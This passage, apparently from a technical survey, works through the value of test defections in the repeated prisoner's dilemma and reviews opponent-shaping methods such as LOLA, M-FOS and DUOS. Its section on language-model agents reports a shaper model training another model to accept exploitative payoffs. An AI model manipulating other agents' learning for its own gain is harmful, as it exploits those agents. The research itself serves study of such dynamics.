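- *Grim trigger* cooperates until the prober defects once, and then defects for ever.

The co-player's type is the rule it follows, and its disposition is what it is currently set to do under that rule. A defection changes the disposition of a co-player that follows tit for tat or grim trigger, but not of one that cooperates unconditionally. All three types always cooperate with a prober that always cooperates, so the prober can tell them apart only by defecting.

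### What one test defection is worth

The values in this part are new calculations. Cooperating for ever is worth 3 × 10 = 30 against each of the three co-players. Defecting for ever against the unconditional cooperator is worth 5 × 10 = 50, so a prober that identifies this co-player can gain 20.

Suppose the prober knows that the co-player is either the unconditional cooperator or grim trigger. If it defects against grim trigger, it gets 5 in that round and at most 1 in every later round, so its discounted total is at most 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. The co-player's next move reveals its type, but the prober can no longer use that information. It should keep defecting in either case, because the unconditional cooperator will never retaliate and grim trigger will defect in every later round whatever the prober does.

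The test is therefore a bet on the co-player's type, and it is worthwhile only if the probability that the co-player is an unconditional cooperator exceeds 4/9. At even odds, the bet has an expected payoff of 32. If Howard's clairvoyant named the type beforehand, the prober could defect against the cooperator and cooperate with grim trigger, for an average payoff of 40. Knowing the type is thus worth 8 before the first defection and nothing afterwards.

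If the alternative to the unconditional cooperator is tit for tat, the prober can defect once, cooperate once, and then act on what it has seen. Tit for tat retaliates in the second round, when the prober gets 0, and then cooperates again, so the total is 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. Against the unconditional cooperator, the same plan gives 5 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 50 = 48.2. Compared with cooperating throughout, which gives 30, the prober risks losing 0.7 for a chance of gaining 18.2. The test is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the partner is an unconditional cooperator is more than 1 in 27.

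| Plan | Unconditional cooperator | Tit for tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate for ever | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Defect for ever | 50 | 14 | 14 |
| Defect once, cooperate once, then play the best reply to the type | 48.2 | 29.3 | 13.1 |

In the last plan, the prober cooperates in the second round before it knows whether the co-player will retaliate. If the probability that the co-player is an unconditional cooperator is above about 46 per cent, the prober does better to defect in the second round too, then restore cooperation if the co-player turns out to be playing tit for tat. At even odds this plan is worth 38.9, and a clairvoyant would get only 1.1 more. The prober can get almost the full value of the information because it can repair the cooperation that its defections disrupt.

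A prober that considers all three co-players equally likely has much less to gain. Retaliation in the second round could come from tit for tat or grim trigger, and the prober has to cooperate again to find out which. Its best plan starts with two defections. If the co-player retaliates, the prober cooperates once and then defects while watching whether the co-player has resumed cooperating. This plan is worth 50 against the unconditional cooperator, 27.3 against tit for tat and 13.2 against grim trigger. The average is 30.15, barely more than the 30 the prober would get without testing.

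The prober's only reason to cooperate in this game is to influence the co-player's later moves, so an objective that ignores that influence may remove the reason to cooperate.

### Degrees of reversibility

*Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2008) uses the unconditional cooperator and grim trigger to show that no learner can play optimally against every opponent. The learner must defect to tell the two apart, and it then loses any chance of lasting cooperation with grim trigger. The paper uses payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, but the argument is the same.

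They also tested a co-player between tit for tat and grim trigger. It defects if the learner has defected in any of a fixed number of recent rounds. A learner that defects once to probe this co-player must then cooperate for that many rounds, earning nothing, before the co-player cooperates again. With the payoffs used here, one defection followed by those rounds of cooperation gives the following totals.

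| Rounds the co-player remembers | Value of defecting once and repairing the damage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.3 |
| 2 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 20.9 |
| 10 | 14.4 |
| 11 | 13.5 |

Defecting for ever is worth 14 against each of these co-players. If the co-player remembers 11 rounds or more, the prober could still regain its cooperation, but would lose more than it gained by doing so. For this prober, such a co-player is therefore no different from grim trigger once the test is over.

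Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the loss from the test defection from 0.7 to 0.97 against tit for tat, and from 16 to 196 against grim trigger. As the prober becomes more patient, the loss approaches 1 against tit for tat, where the test is reversible, but grows without limit against grim trigger, where it is irreversible. Patience usually favours exploration because the prober has more time to use what it learns, but here it also increases the loss from permanently ending cooperation.

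Chakraborty and Stone's learning algorithm, LoE-AIM, treats the recent history of moves as the state of a system in which the co-player's rule determines the next state. After a familiar history, it predicts the co-player's reply from earlier replies. After an unfamiliar one, it assumes that the co-player will make the move that suits the learner best, so it tends to explore what it has not yet tried. Chakraborty and Stone proved that the algorithm eventually plays optimally if the system is *ergodic*, meaning that the players can get from any recent history to any other. Grim trigger violates this condition because, once it starts defecting, the players can never get back to a history in which it has recently cooperated. The algorithm's optimistic assumption would make it defect against grim trigger in the first round.

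They suggest learning from a series of similar opponents as a remedy. For example, an auctioneer who sells to many bidders from the same population can treat each sale as a fresh start. In effect, the prober gives up some payoff with one co-player to get information it can use with the next.

A new calculation shows when testing one co-player is worthwhile for what it reveals about the others. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that everyone in a population is an unconditional cooperator and a 0.8 chance that everyone is grim trigger. Testing the first co-player gives the prober an expected payoff of 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 14 = 21.2, which is 8.8 less than cooperating with it. The prober then knows which type the others are, so its expected payoff with each later co-player is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 34, a gain of 4. If later payoffs are not discounted, the total gain exceeds the initial loss when the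 prober expects to meet at least three more co-players. If the first co-player is grim trigger, it stays hostile and also loses payoff because of the test.

### Looking ahead with several models of the co-player

Exploring at random is a poor way to test co-players that may never forgive. An agent that otherwise cooperates but defects in a random 5 per cent of rounds is more likely than not to set off grim trigger within 14 rounds. In *Exploration Strategies for Model-based Learning in Multi-agent Systems*, Carmel and Markovitch (1999) looked for better ways to explore when the co-player is a deterministic finite-state machine. Such a machine has a limited number of internal states, each with a fixed move, and the other player's moves determine which state comes next. An unconditional cooperator needs only one state. Tit for tat and grim trigger each need two, one for cooperating and one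 for defecting, but grim trigger can never leave the defecting state.

Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, combined a learned model of the opponent with exploration. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, their agent did better than both non-adaptive agents and reinforcement learning agents, which adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they receive. Exploration significantly improved their agent's performance.

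An agent with only one model can still be badly wrong about what it has not tried. After a hundred rounds of mutual cooperation, the simplest machine consistent with the record is the unconditional cooperator, and an agent that believed this would start defecting. The remedy that Carmel and Markovitch (1998) proposed is a *mixed opponent model*, which assigns a probability to each of several machines. Their method runs as follows:

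1. The agent finds a set of machines that fit the co-player's past behaviour and gives each a probability.
2. For each move it could make, it looks ahead at how the encounter might continue against each machine.
3. It evaluates the move by its long-run contribution to both expected utility and knowledge of the co-player's strategy.

With the three co-players above, the lookahead would show that a defection makes grim trigger defect forever, even while the agent still thinks the unconditional cooperator is more likely. Whether the agent defects would then depend on the probabilities it assigns to the co-players, as in the 4/9 threshold.

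Their algorithm efficiently finds a nearly optimal exploration strategy for a given mixed model, and it did better than other exploration methods in experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Learning the finite-state machines from observed behaviour is harder. Albrecht and Stone point out that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method can solve it quickly in every case, even approximately.

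Carmel and Markovitch name knowledge as a separate consideration, but their method does not account for influence separately. A move's expected long-run utility already includes its effect on the co-player's internal state. A defection that makes a co-player easier to exploit would therefore score well even if it revealed nothing about the co-player.

### Adding up the value of information about other learners

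Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe what an action can do for an agent that is learning alongside others. It can bring an immediate reward and affect how the others behave later. It can also improve the agent's knowledge of the game and of the others' strategies.

Their full model combines all four effects in one expected return. The agent holds probabilities over possible games and over possible strategies, and it keeps as much of the history as it needs to predict the others' next moves. For each action, it considers every possible response and outcome, updates its beliefs, and adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action. As in implicit dual control, the model doesn't need to score information separately, and it counts any change in the others' behaviour in the same sum.

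The full calculation is usually infeasible, so they proposed two approximations. One looks a single step ahead, updates the agent's beliefs for each possible outcome, and then treats those beliefs as fixed. The other scores information separately:

1. The agent draws a sample of possible games from its beliefs. In the experiments, it drew five.
2. It solves each game, given its beliefs about the other agents, and averages the results to estimate the value of each action.
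3. For each action, it calculates how much it would gain by learning the action's true value.
4. It adds the average gain to the action's estimated value and chooses the action with the highest total.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested both approximations on games in which the players have identical interests and must coordinate. In the *penalty game*, each player has three options. Each gets 10 if they both choose the first or both choose the last, and 2 if they both choose the middle one. If one chooses the first and the other the last, both receive a penalty. The researchers compared the approximations with algorithms that optimistically pursue the best outcome, regardless of the losses along the way.

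With a penalty of 20 and a discount factor of 0.95, the optimistic algorithms settled on one of the best outcomes in nearly all of their 30 runs. The agents with a separate information score did so in 25 runs and the one-step agents in 14, but both earned significantly more total discounted reward than the optimistic algorithms because they incurred fewer penalties. When the penalty rose to 100, even agents with good initial information about the rewards settled for the safe payoff of 2 in most runs (22 and 23 of 30).

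The results were less uniform in other settings. At a discount factor of 0.75, the general-purpose learning algorithm WoLF-PHC earned more in the penalty game than the agents that scored information separately. In another game, players could take a safe payoff of 6 or try to coordinate for 10 at the risk of losing 10. When moves rarely misfired and the discount factor was 0.99, the agents that scored information separately found the best policy in 18 of 30 runs, and WoLF-PHC found it in one. At 0.75, those agents found it in 15 runs and WoLF-PHC in 17.

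These experiments are evidence that an agent can benefit from weighing the losses from exploration against its value, but they provide little evidence about influence. The agents predicted each other only from the frequencies of past moves, a method called fictitious play, so they did not expect their own next move to change what the other did later. The full model included influence, but the beliefs used in the experiments did not.

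In the prisoner's dilemma, testing a co-player is pointless for an agent that believes the co-player cooperates with a fixed probability q. Defecting gives an expected payoff of 1 + 4q per round, and cooperating gives 3q. Defecting is better at every value of q, so learning q would never change the agent's move and is therefore worth nothing. The agent would defect from the start and score a total of 14 against both tit for tat and grim trigger.

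Another new calculation shows that the separate information score can also favour the worse choice when a probe does permanent damage. Suppose the prober chooses between cooperating for ever and defecting for ever, and thinks its partner is an unconditional cooperator with probability 0.4 and grim trigger with probability 0.6. Cooperating is worth 30, and defecting is worth 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 14 = 28.4. But there is a 0.4 chance that the true value of defecting is 50, 20 more than cooperating, so the method adds 0.4 × 20 = 8 to its score. Defecting then scores 36.4, and the prober defects even though cooperating has the higher expected value.

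That gain would be real if the prober could learn the value of defecting without defecting. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier acknowledge that trying an action falls far short of revealing its value perfectly. In this example, defecting does reveal the partner's type perfectly, but the score is still wrong because the prober can no longer cooperate with grim trigger afterward. A designer who scores information separately has to count only information the prober can still use.

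### Planning against complete types

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, studied an algorithm that includes the value of a probe without any bonus. Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA, starts with a list of types in the wider sense of complete behavioural rules, such as tit for tat and grim trigger. In every round, HBA does the following:

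1. It updates the probability of each type according to how well that type predicted the co-player's moves.
2. For each action of its own, it predicts how each type would respond, and how its beliefs would change after each response.
3. It adds the immediate payoff to the value of its best next action under those new beliefs, and repeats this as far ahead as it can.
4. It weights the results by the probabilities of the types and responses, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

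Albrecht and colleagues note that HBA needs no deliberate exploration if the co-player's true type is on its list and the algorithm looks far enough ahead.

If the partner is equally likely to be an unconditional cooperator or tit for tat, an HBA agent that looked far enough ahead would value defecting immediately at 38.9, as calculated earlier, and cooperating first and testing in the next round at 38.0. It would therefore defect at once. The 38.9 combines the payoff of 5 from the defection, the benefit of knowing the partner's type and the payoff lost in restoring cooperation with tit for tat. HBA calculates only this combined expected return, not separate values for information and influence.

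One of their examples resembles grim trigger but adds chance. The co-player cooperates if the agent cooperated in the previous round. If the agent defected, the co-player starts defecting forever with probability 0.1 if it is one type and 0.5 if it is the other. They use this example to show that an agent can learn to predict a co-player perfectly without ever being certain of its type. Once the co-player has started defecting forever, the agent knows what it will do next, but either type could have reacted that way.

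In this example, information can also arrive too late to affect the agent's choice. With the payoffs used here and both types equally likely beforehand, a co-player that turns hostile is 83 per cent likely to be the more sensitive type, but the agent should then defect for ever whichever type it is. If the co-player does not turn hostile, the agent can still use what it has learned, but the evidence is weaker, as the co-player is 64 per cent likely to be the more tolerant type.

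Knowing the type in advance would be worth about 0.5, because defecting forever against the tolerant type yields 31.1, slightly more than the 30 from cooperating. Defecting once and then cooperating unless the co-player turns hostile yields only 26.3, so the agent would give up 3.7 for information worth at most about 0.5.

Albrecht and colleagues tested HBA on all 78 essentially different games with two players, two moves each and no tied preferences. They gave it ten types, always including the co-player's true one, and varied its initial probabilities for them. The types included "trigger" agents, which play safe forever once the other player departs from an agreed sequence of moves, as well as decision trees and small neural networks produced by evolutionary algorithms. HBA played each game ten times against each of three kinds of opponent. Each play lasted 100 rounds against a generated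 type and 10,000 against either of two versions of fictitious play.

HBA often identified its co-player's true type within three to five rounds, and in most cases within 20. Its initial beliefs still often had a significant effect on its long-run payoff. Different initial beliefs led it to make different opening moves, which changed how the co-player responded, and the two could then settle into a different pattern of play that continued even after HBA had identified the type.

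HBA consistently earned higher payoffs when its initial beliefs favoured types from which it could earn a lot. When they favoured types likely to do well themselves, the co-player earned more and the results were fairer. The beliefs had these effects by changing HBA's opening moves, and did not influence the co-player's actual type. A designer can therefore steer a co-player by changing HBA's initial beliefs, without changing HBA's reward function.

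Looking further ahead sometimes reduced the effect of the initial beliefs, because HBA could recognise a poor opening and guide play back to something better. In other cases it increased the effect, because differences between types that appear only after several rounds began to influence the opening moves. An agent cannot restore cooperation once it has set off a trigger agent, however far ahead it looks, so it has to foresee that reaction before its first test.

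## Co-players that learn from how they are treated

Tit for tat responds to a defection by defecting, but its rule never changes. A learning program can also change its rule. If it adjusts its rule to earn more, a partner that always cooperates will gradually teach it to defect, while one that rewards cooperation and punishes defection can teach it to cooperate. Researchers call deliberate influence on another agent's learning *opponent shaping*, which *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines as acting "to manipulate the coplayer's learning dynamics".

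A learning program's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Their current values are its disposition, and each learning step changes them. Its type consists of its starting values and its learning method. One well-known shaping method puts the agent's incentive to steer the program's learning in a separate term of a formula, which a designer can delete.

### Looking one learning step ahead

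The simplest kind of learner computes the *gradient* of its expected return, which is the rate at which the return would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then moves its parameters a small step in the direction that increases its return, and the *learning rate* sets the size of the step. A *naive learner* does this as if the other player would not change.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed an agent, LOLA, that evaluates its return after the co-player's next learning step. Suppose each player has one parameter, x for the agent and y for the co-player, and their expected returns are V₁ and V₂. A naive co-player with learning rate α will change y by

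Δy = α · ∂V₂/∂y

so the agent evaluates V₁(x, y + Δy) instead of V₁(x, y). For a small step, this is approximately

V₁ + Δy · ∂V₁/∂y

Both factors in the product can depend on x, so differentiating with respect to x gives three parts:

∂V₁/∂x + Δy · ∂²V₁/∂x∂y + (∂Δy/∂x) · ∂V₁/∂y

A naive learner would use the *ordinary gradient*, ∂V₁/∂x. The *anticipation term*, which contains Δy, corrects it for where the co-player is about to move. The *shaping term*, which contains ∂Δy/∂x, accounts for how the agent's choice changes that move and what the change is worth to the agent.

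In a simple game, the agent's return is xy and the co-player's is −xy. In a new calculation with x and y both at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the co-player is about to change y by −0.1x, which is −0.1.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | y | 1 |
| Anticipation term | −0.1x × 1 | −0.1 |
| Shaping term | −0.1 × x | −0.1 |
| Total | | 0.8 |

Raising x will bring the agent 0.9 per unit rather than 1, because y is about to fall from 1 to 0.9. Raising x also makes the co-player lower y further, which reduces the gain by another 0.1 per unit, to 0.8. This matches the derivative of the agent's return one step ahead, x(y − 0.1x), which is y − 0.2x, or 0.8 at x = y = 1.

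The two corrections are equal here because the game is zero-sum. The full anticipation term is α · ∂V₂/∂y · ∂²V₁/∂x∂y, and the shaping term is the same expression with V₁ and V₂ swapped. The two are therefore always equal when one player's gain is the other's loss or when both players receive the same return. They can differ only when the players' interests partly conflict.

For example, let x be how generously the agent treats the co-player and y how much the co-player cooperates. The agent's return is y − 0.05x, so each unit of generosity lowers it by 0.05. The co-player's return is xy, so it gains more from cooperating with a generous agent. At the same parameters and learning rate, the ordinary gradient is −0.05, the anticipation term is 0 and the shaping term is 0.1. The agent would become less generous without the shaping term, but with it the agent becomes more generous because generosity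 will teach the co-player to cooperate.

### Predicting learning without directing it

Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipation term from their published rule because they were interested in shaping. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) restored it and examined what happens without the shaping term. The paper calls the resulting rule *LookAhead* and credits its discovery to a 2010 paper by Zhang and Lesser.

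A LookAhead agent predicts the co-player's next step from both players' current parameters. It then treats the predicted step as a fixed number when it calculates its gradient, using an operation called a stop-gradient. In the zero-sum game, LookAhead gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The agent accounts for the fact that y is about to fall, but not that a different x would make y fall by a different amount.

The agent still affects the co-player's learning, but only as a side effect. Letcher and colleagues argue that ignoring this effect is also more accurate in one respect, because when both players update at the same time, the co-player cannot see the agent's new parameters until the next step.

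LookAhead removes only some of the rewards for influence. In a repeated game, V₁ includes how the co-player's current rule will respond to the agent's moves, so an agent facing tit for tat can still benefit from cooperating to keep its partner cooperative. It loses credit only for changing tit for tat into another rule.

### What each rule does in the prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.96. Each player's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The payoffs were −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, it received 0 and the other received −3.

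| Pairing | Average payoff per round | Runs that ended in tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.98 each | 20.8% |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.06 each | 81.0% |

These figures come from 50 runs in which every agent calculated its gradients exactly. When the agents estimated their gradients from sampled games, LOLA's average fell to −1.17 and its share of tit for tat to 66.4 per cent, while naive learners still averaged −1.98.

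Letcher and colleagues repeated the comparison with LookAhead over 300 runs. LookAhead agents mostly defected, as naive learners did. In their plot of the results, where always defecting gives a loss of 2 per round and tit for tat a loss of 1, LOLA with all three parts stayed close to 1. Since the original form of LOLA also reached cooperation without the anticipation term, the shaping term accounts for the difference.

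Moving towards tit for tat gains an agent little immediately against a partner that currently mostly defects. The benefit comes later, because the partner learns to cooperate when the agent answers defection with retaliation and cooperation with cooperation. Only the shaping term accounts for this benefit, so removing it lowers each player's payoff by almost 1 per round in this game.

Being shaped can benefit the co-player. In another set of runs, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.54. The naive learner scored lower than the LOLA agent, but still did better than the −1.99 that naive learners averaged against each other. A designer who removes all reward for steering would also lose this improvement.

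Shaping can also hurt both players. Letcher and colleagues imagined two cyclists on a tandem who face in opposite directions. Each prefers to pedal forwards, but both suffer if their efforts don't balance. Each LOLA agent pushes harder, expecting the other to give way, which Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agents end up with an average loss of 4/9 instead of 0. Letcher and colleagues proved that LookAhead, by contrast, converges to a stable solution in every game with sufficiently smooth returns, if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps.

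Their own method, Stable Opponent Shaping, multiplies the shaping term by a number between 0 and 1. It lowers this number when shaping would work against LookAhead or when the players are near a stable solution. The method cooperated as well as LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma and avoided LOLA's losses in the tandem game. A designer can therefore reduce the reward for steering by degrees, although Letcher and colleagues chose the amount for stability, not to protect the co-player.

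### No value of information in the formula

A designer of probes needs an objective that rewards learning about the co-player without rewarding steering it. Deleting LOLA's shaping term removes a reward for steering, but the remaining formula doesn't reward learning. LOLA's derivation assumes that the co-player's parameters and learning rule are known, so the agent has nothing to find out.

Adding uncertainty to the zero-sum example does not change this. Suppose the agent considers y equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The average ordinary gradient is still 1 and both corrections are still −0.1, so the total is 0.8, as it was when the agent knew that y was 1. Learning the true value would be useful because the total would then be 0.3 or 1.3, and the agent would take a different step. But the formula doesn't include the value of choosing an x that helps the agent learn y, because the calculation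 ends with the co-player's response, before the agent could act on what it learned.

Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that does not know the co-player's parameters. It estimates them from observed moves and uses the estimates in the formula as if they were correct. In control theory, such an agent is called certainty equivalent. It learns about the co-player only as a side effect of its moves, because it does not choose them to improve its estimates.

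"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" compares LOLA agents that know each other's parameters with LOLA agents that have to estimate them. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player earns a point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Naive learners took both colours indiscriminately. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time when they knew each other's parameters, and about 60 per cent when they had to estimate them. Better knowledge of the co-player would evidently have helped, but the gap does not measure the value of information to one agent, because both players' knowledge differed between the two versions.

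Another new example shows that adding uncertainty to LookAhead would not be enough to produce an agent that probes well. Suppose the agent in the zero-sum game knows y but not the co-player's learning rate α, and observes y − αx with some noise after the co-player's next step. As with the controller's unknown gain, the agent learns more about α the further x is from 0, and learns nothing about it when x = 0.

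A stop-gradient treats the co-player's response as unaffected by x, so it would remove the agent's reason to choose an informative x as well as its reason to steer the co-player. LOLA's shaping term is easy to delete because the formula uses the co-player's response only as something the agent can influence. For a probe, the designer has to keep that response as evidence while ignoring what the agent gains by influencing it.

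### One return for many learning steps

LOLA looks only one step ahead and assumes that its co-player is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption makes LOLA inconsistent against any other kind of learner, including another LOLA agent. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) avoids both problems with M-FOS, which learns by trial and error how a co-player's learning responds to its actions.

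M-FOS plays a *meta-game* in which each move is a whole episode of the original game:

1. The agent chooses a policy for the next episode.
2. The two players play the episode, and the agent receives its return.
3. The co-player updates its parameters by its own learning method.
4. The agent chooses another policy, and the process repeats, for example over 100 episodes.

Lu and colleagues trained the agent to maximize its total return over all episodes. They used both PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations. Each experiment in the table consisted of ten runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the LOLA tests.

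| M-FOS plays against | Trained with | M-FOS | Co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | PPO | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| Naive learner | Genetic algorithm | −0.75 | −1.69 |
| LOLA | PPO | −1.03 | −1.02 |
| LOLA | Genetic algorithm | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | PPO | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS starts by playing tit for tat until the naive learner cooperates. It then alternates between defecting and a policy that rewards the learner just enough to keep it cooperating. The learner adapts too slowly to escape, and ends up with less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. LOLA's influence, by contrast, left a naive learner better off.

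The results depend on how Lu and colleagues trained the agent. M-FOS exploited LOLA only when they trained it with the genetic algorithm, and drew with LOLA when they used PPO. Cooperation between two M-FOS agents came from a training schedule that began with naive learners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents.

Unlike the three-part gradient, M-FOS's objective has no separate term for steering. An early episode may both reveal how the co-player learns and change what it has learned, and the objective counts both effects through higher returns in later episodes. As in implicit dual control, information has value only through its use, and the same total includes the value of influence.

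In the small matrix games, M-FOS could also see both players' current policies, so it had little to discover by probing. In a version of the Coin Game, it saw only past play and had to infer from earlier episodes how the co-player was changing. It scored 44.26 against a PPO learner that scored −24.62, while two PPO learners playing each other scored 4.25 each. These scores do not show how much M-FOS gained from the inference and how much from steering the co-player.

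Some later methods do keep a separate term. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a formula called Advantage Alignment, derived by Duque and colleagues in 2025. An action's *advantage* is how much better it is for a player than that player's usual behaviour in the same situation. With two players, the agent replaces its own advantage A₁ with

A₁ + βγ · S₁ · A₂

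where A₂ is the co-player's advantage, γ is the discount factor and S₁ is the discounted sum of the agent's earlier advantages. If things have recently gone well for the agent, S₁ is positive and the formula favours actions that also benefit the co-player. If they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt the co-player. The co-player thereby learns that treating the agent well pays. Setting β to zero removes this incentive, but the formula, like LOLA's, has no term for learning about the co-player.

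### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts the many-episode approach to language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and chose each move by producing a single word or letter. One copy was a naive learner that updated its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, so its return included the effects of its play on the naive learner's updates. The shaper's prompt contained the latest moves and a running count of each outcome.

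Each figure below is an average payoff per round after training. The baseline pairs two naive learners.

| Game | Baseline, each player | Shaper | Naive learner with a shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gave each player a payoff of 1, so the shaper taught the other model to accept far less than it could have had by defecting. In the stag hunt, where both players do best if they trust each other to hunt the larger animal, the shaper helped both players. The method is the same in all three games, and whether the co-player benefits depends on what the shaper gains by teaching it.

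Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested whether the shaper succeeded only because it received more information. They gave one of two naive learners a summary of the current episode, and found that this extra information alone did not enable it to shape the other. The test does not show how much the shaper's longer record helped, because the shaper also received credit for returns over several of the co-player's updates.

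The shaper exploited co-players that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. But the researchers trained a separate shaper for each, so no shaper had to find out which kind it faced. They used five random seeds for most experiments and only one model, far smaller than current leading ones. It is also unclear what would happen if the models could talk to each other.

### Shaping without seeing inside the co-player

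Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a neural network to act as a learning rule. In use, their method, DUOS, receives both players' moves and its own rewards, but has no access to the co-player's parameters, policy, rewards or learning method. They trained the rule to maximise the agent's return over a whole series of matches, each time starting from a random policy.

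After 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4 per cent. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds. When Lee and colleagues repeated the matches against the naive learner with DUOS's policy frozen, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1 per cent. This is good evidence that DUOS influenced the naive learner's learning, because the naive learner became cooperative only when DUOS kept changing its policy. But freezing the policy also stopped DUOS from using anything it observed about its partner, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much DUOS gained from information.

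Their tournament gives a rough indication of how much a shaper gains from observing a co-player's policy. It included the usual M-FOS, which observes that policy, and a version that observes only its own policy and the moves of the last match. On a scale from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best, the usual version scored 0.58 in the prisoner's dilemma and the restricted version scored 0.29. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, the usual version scored 0.65 and the restricted version scored 0.75. The researchers trained the two versions separately, so some of the difference may come from training.

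DUOS had the highest average score across the tournament's five games, but it did not shape its co-players in every game. In the Coin Game, its rule became almost identical to an ordinary learning rule, and it finished third of five. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the restricted form of the rule they used there.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents another method, which calculates how the agent's actions will change the co-player's beliefs rather than the co-player's policy parameters. The method improved behaviour in some controlled games with mixed motives. In richer games with hidden roles, its success depended heavily on how well the agent estimated future returns and how strongly it weighted the shaping gradient.

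### When having to find out makes an agent easier to steer

Not knowing who its co-player is can make an agent open to influence. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks that remember the moves made so far in an episode. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against partners with fixed, randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agent wasn't told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out during the episode's 100 rounds and adapt.

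The agents learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues traced the result through three further experiments:

1. An agent trained only against the fixed partners learned to identify each one and switch to its best reply within an episode.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to exploit the frozen one's habit of adapting, and pushed it into cooperating on unfair terms.
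3. They then trained two such exploiters against each other. Each one's attempts to extract cooperation made the other more cooperative.

In the main experiment, the researchers also told each agent who its partner was at the start of every episode. A fixed partner's label gave its exact probabilities, and a learning partner's label identified it as a learner. The agents ended in mutual defection when they had this information, and also when the researchers removed the fixed partners from training. Each result held across ten random seeds.

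Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation emerges only when agents have to infer who they are playing with. An agent that watches its partner and adapts gives the partner a way to influence it. When the agents were told who they were playing with, they no longer needed to watch, so they lost this mutual influence and both did worse.

The labels may also have let agents use one policy against learners and another against everyone else. Their games against learners would then closely resemble those in the experiment without fixed partners, which also ended in defection. Under either explanation, a clairvoyant who announced every player's type would change how the players learned to treat each other, so the change in their payoffs would not measure the value of information alone.

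## Co-players that know they are being tested

A co-player that foresees how the prober will use its answer may change the answer, even if the probe has no effect on its disposition. If a seller badly needs money and expects the buyer to bargain harder once he knows this, she will try to hide it. Unlike the co-players in the shaping experiments, she doesn't have to learn this from repeated treatment. Economists have studied such behaviour for decades in factories and regulated firms, where the people being tested usually know what the test is for.

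### The ratchet effect

In a centrally planned economy, a factory that produces more this year may face a higher target next year, so its managers have a reason to produce less than they could. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Workers on piece rates have the same reason to hold back. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) quotes Katz and Kahn's observation that workers do not trust management to keep paying a high rate to people who far exceed the standard.

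*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; journal version 1985) models a planner who doesn't know whether a firm's productivity is high or low. In each of two periods, the planner offers the firm a fixed sum plus a bonus per unit of output. The planner sets the second offer after seeing what the firm produced in the first period, and cannot commit to it in advance.

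A highly productive firm can make the output of an unproductive one at lower cost, so a planner who is unsure of its productivity has to leave it some profit. A planner who is sure can take all of that profit away. The firm therefore compares the cost of concealing its productivity now with the profit it would keep later. Freixas and colleagues proved that each first-period bonus leads to exactly one of three outcomes:

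- If concealment is cheap enough, both kinds of firm produce the same low output and the planner learns nothing.
- If it is expensive enough, each kind produces what suits it best and the planner learns which it is.
- In between, the productive firm conceals its productivity some of the time. High output then reveals the firm's productivity, while low output leaves the planner unsure.

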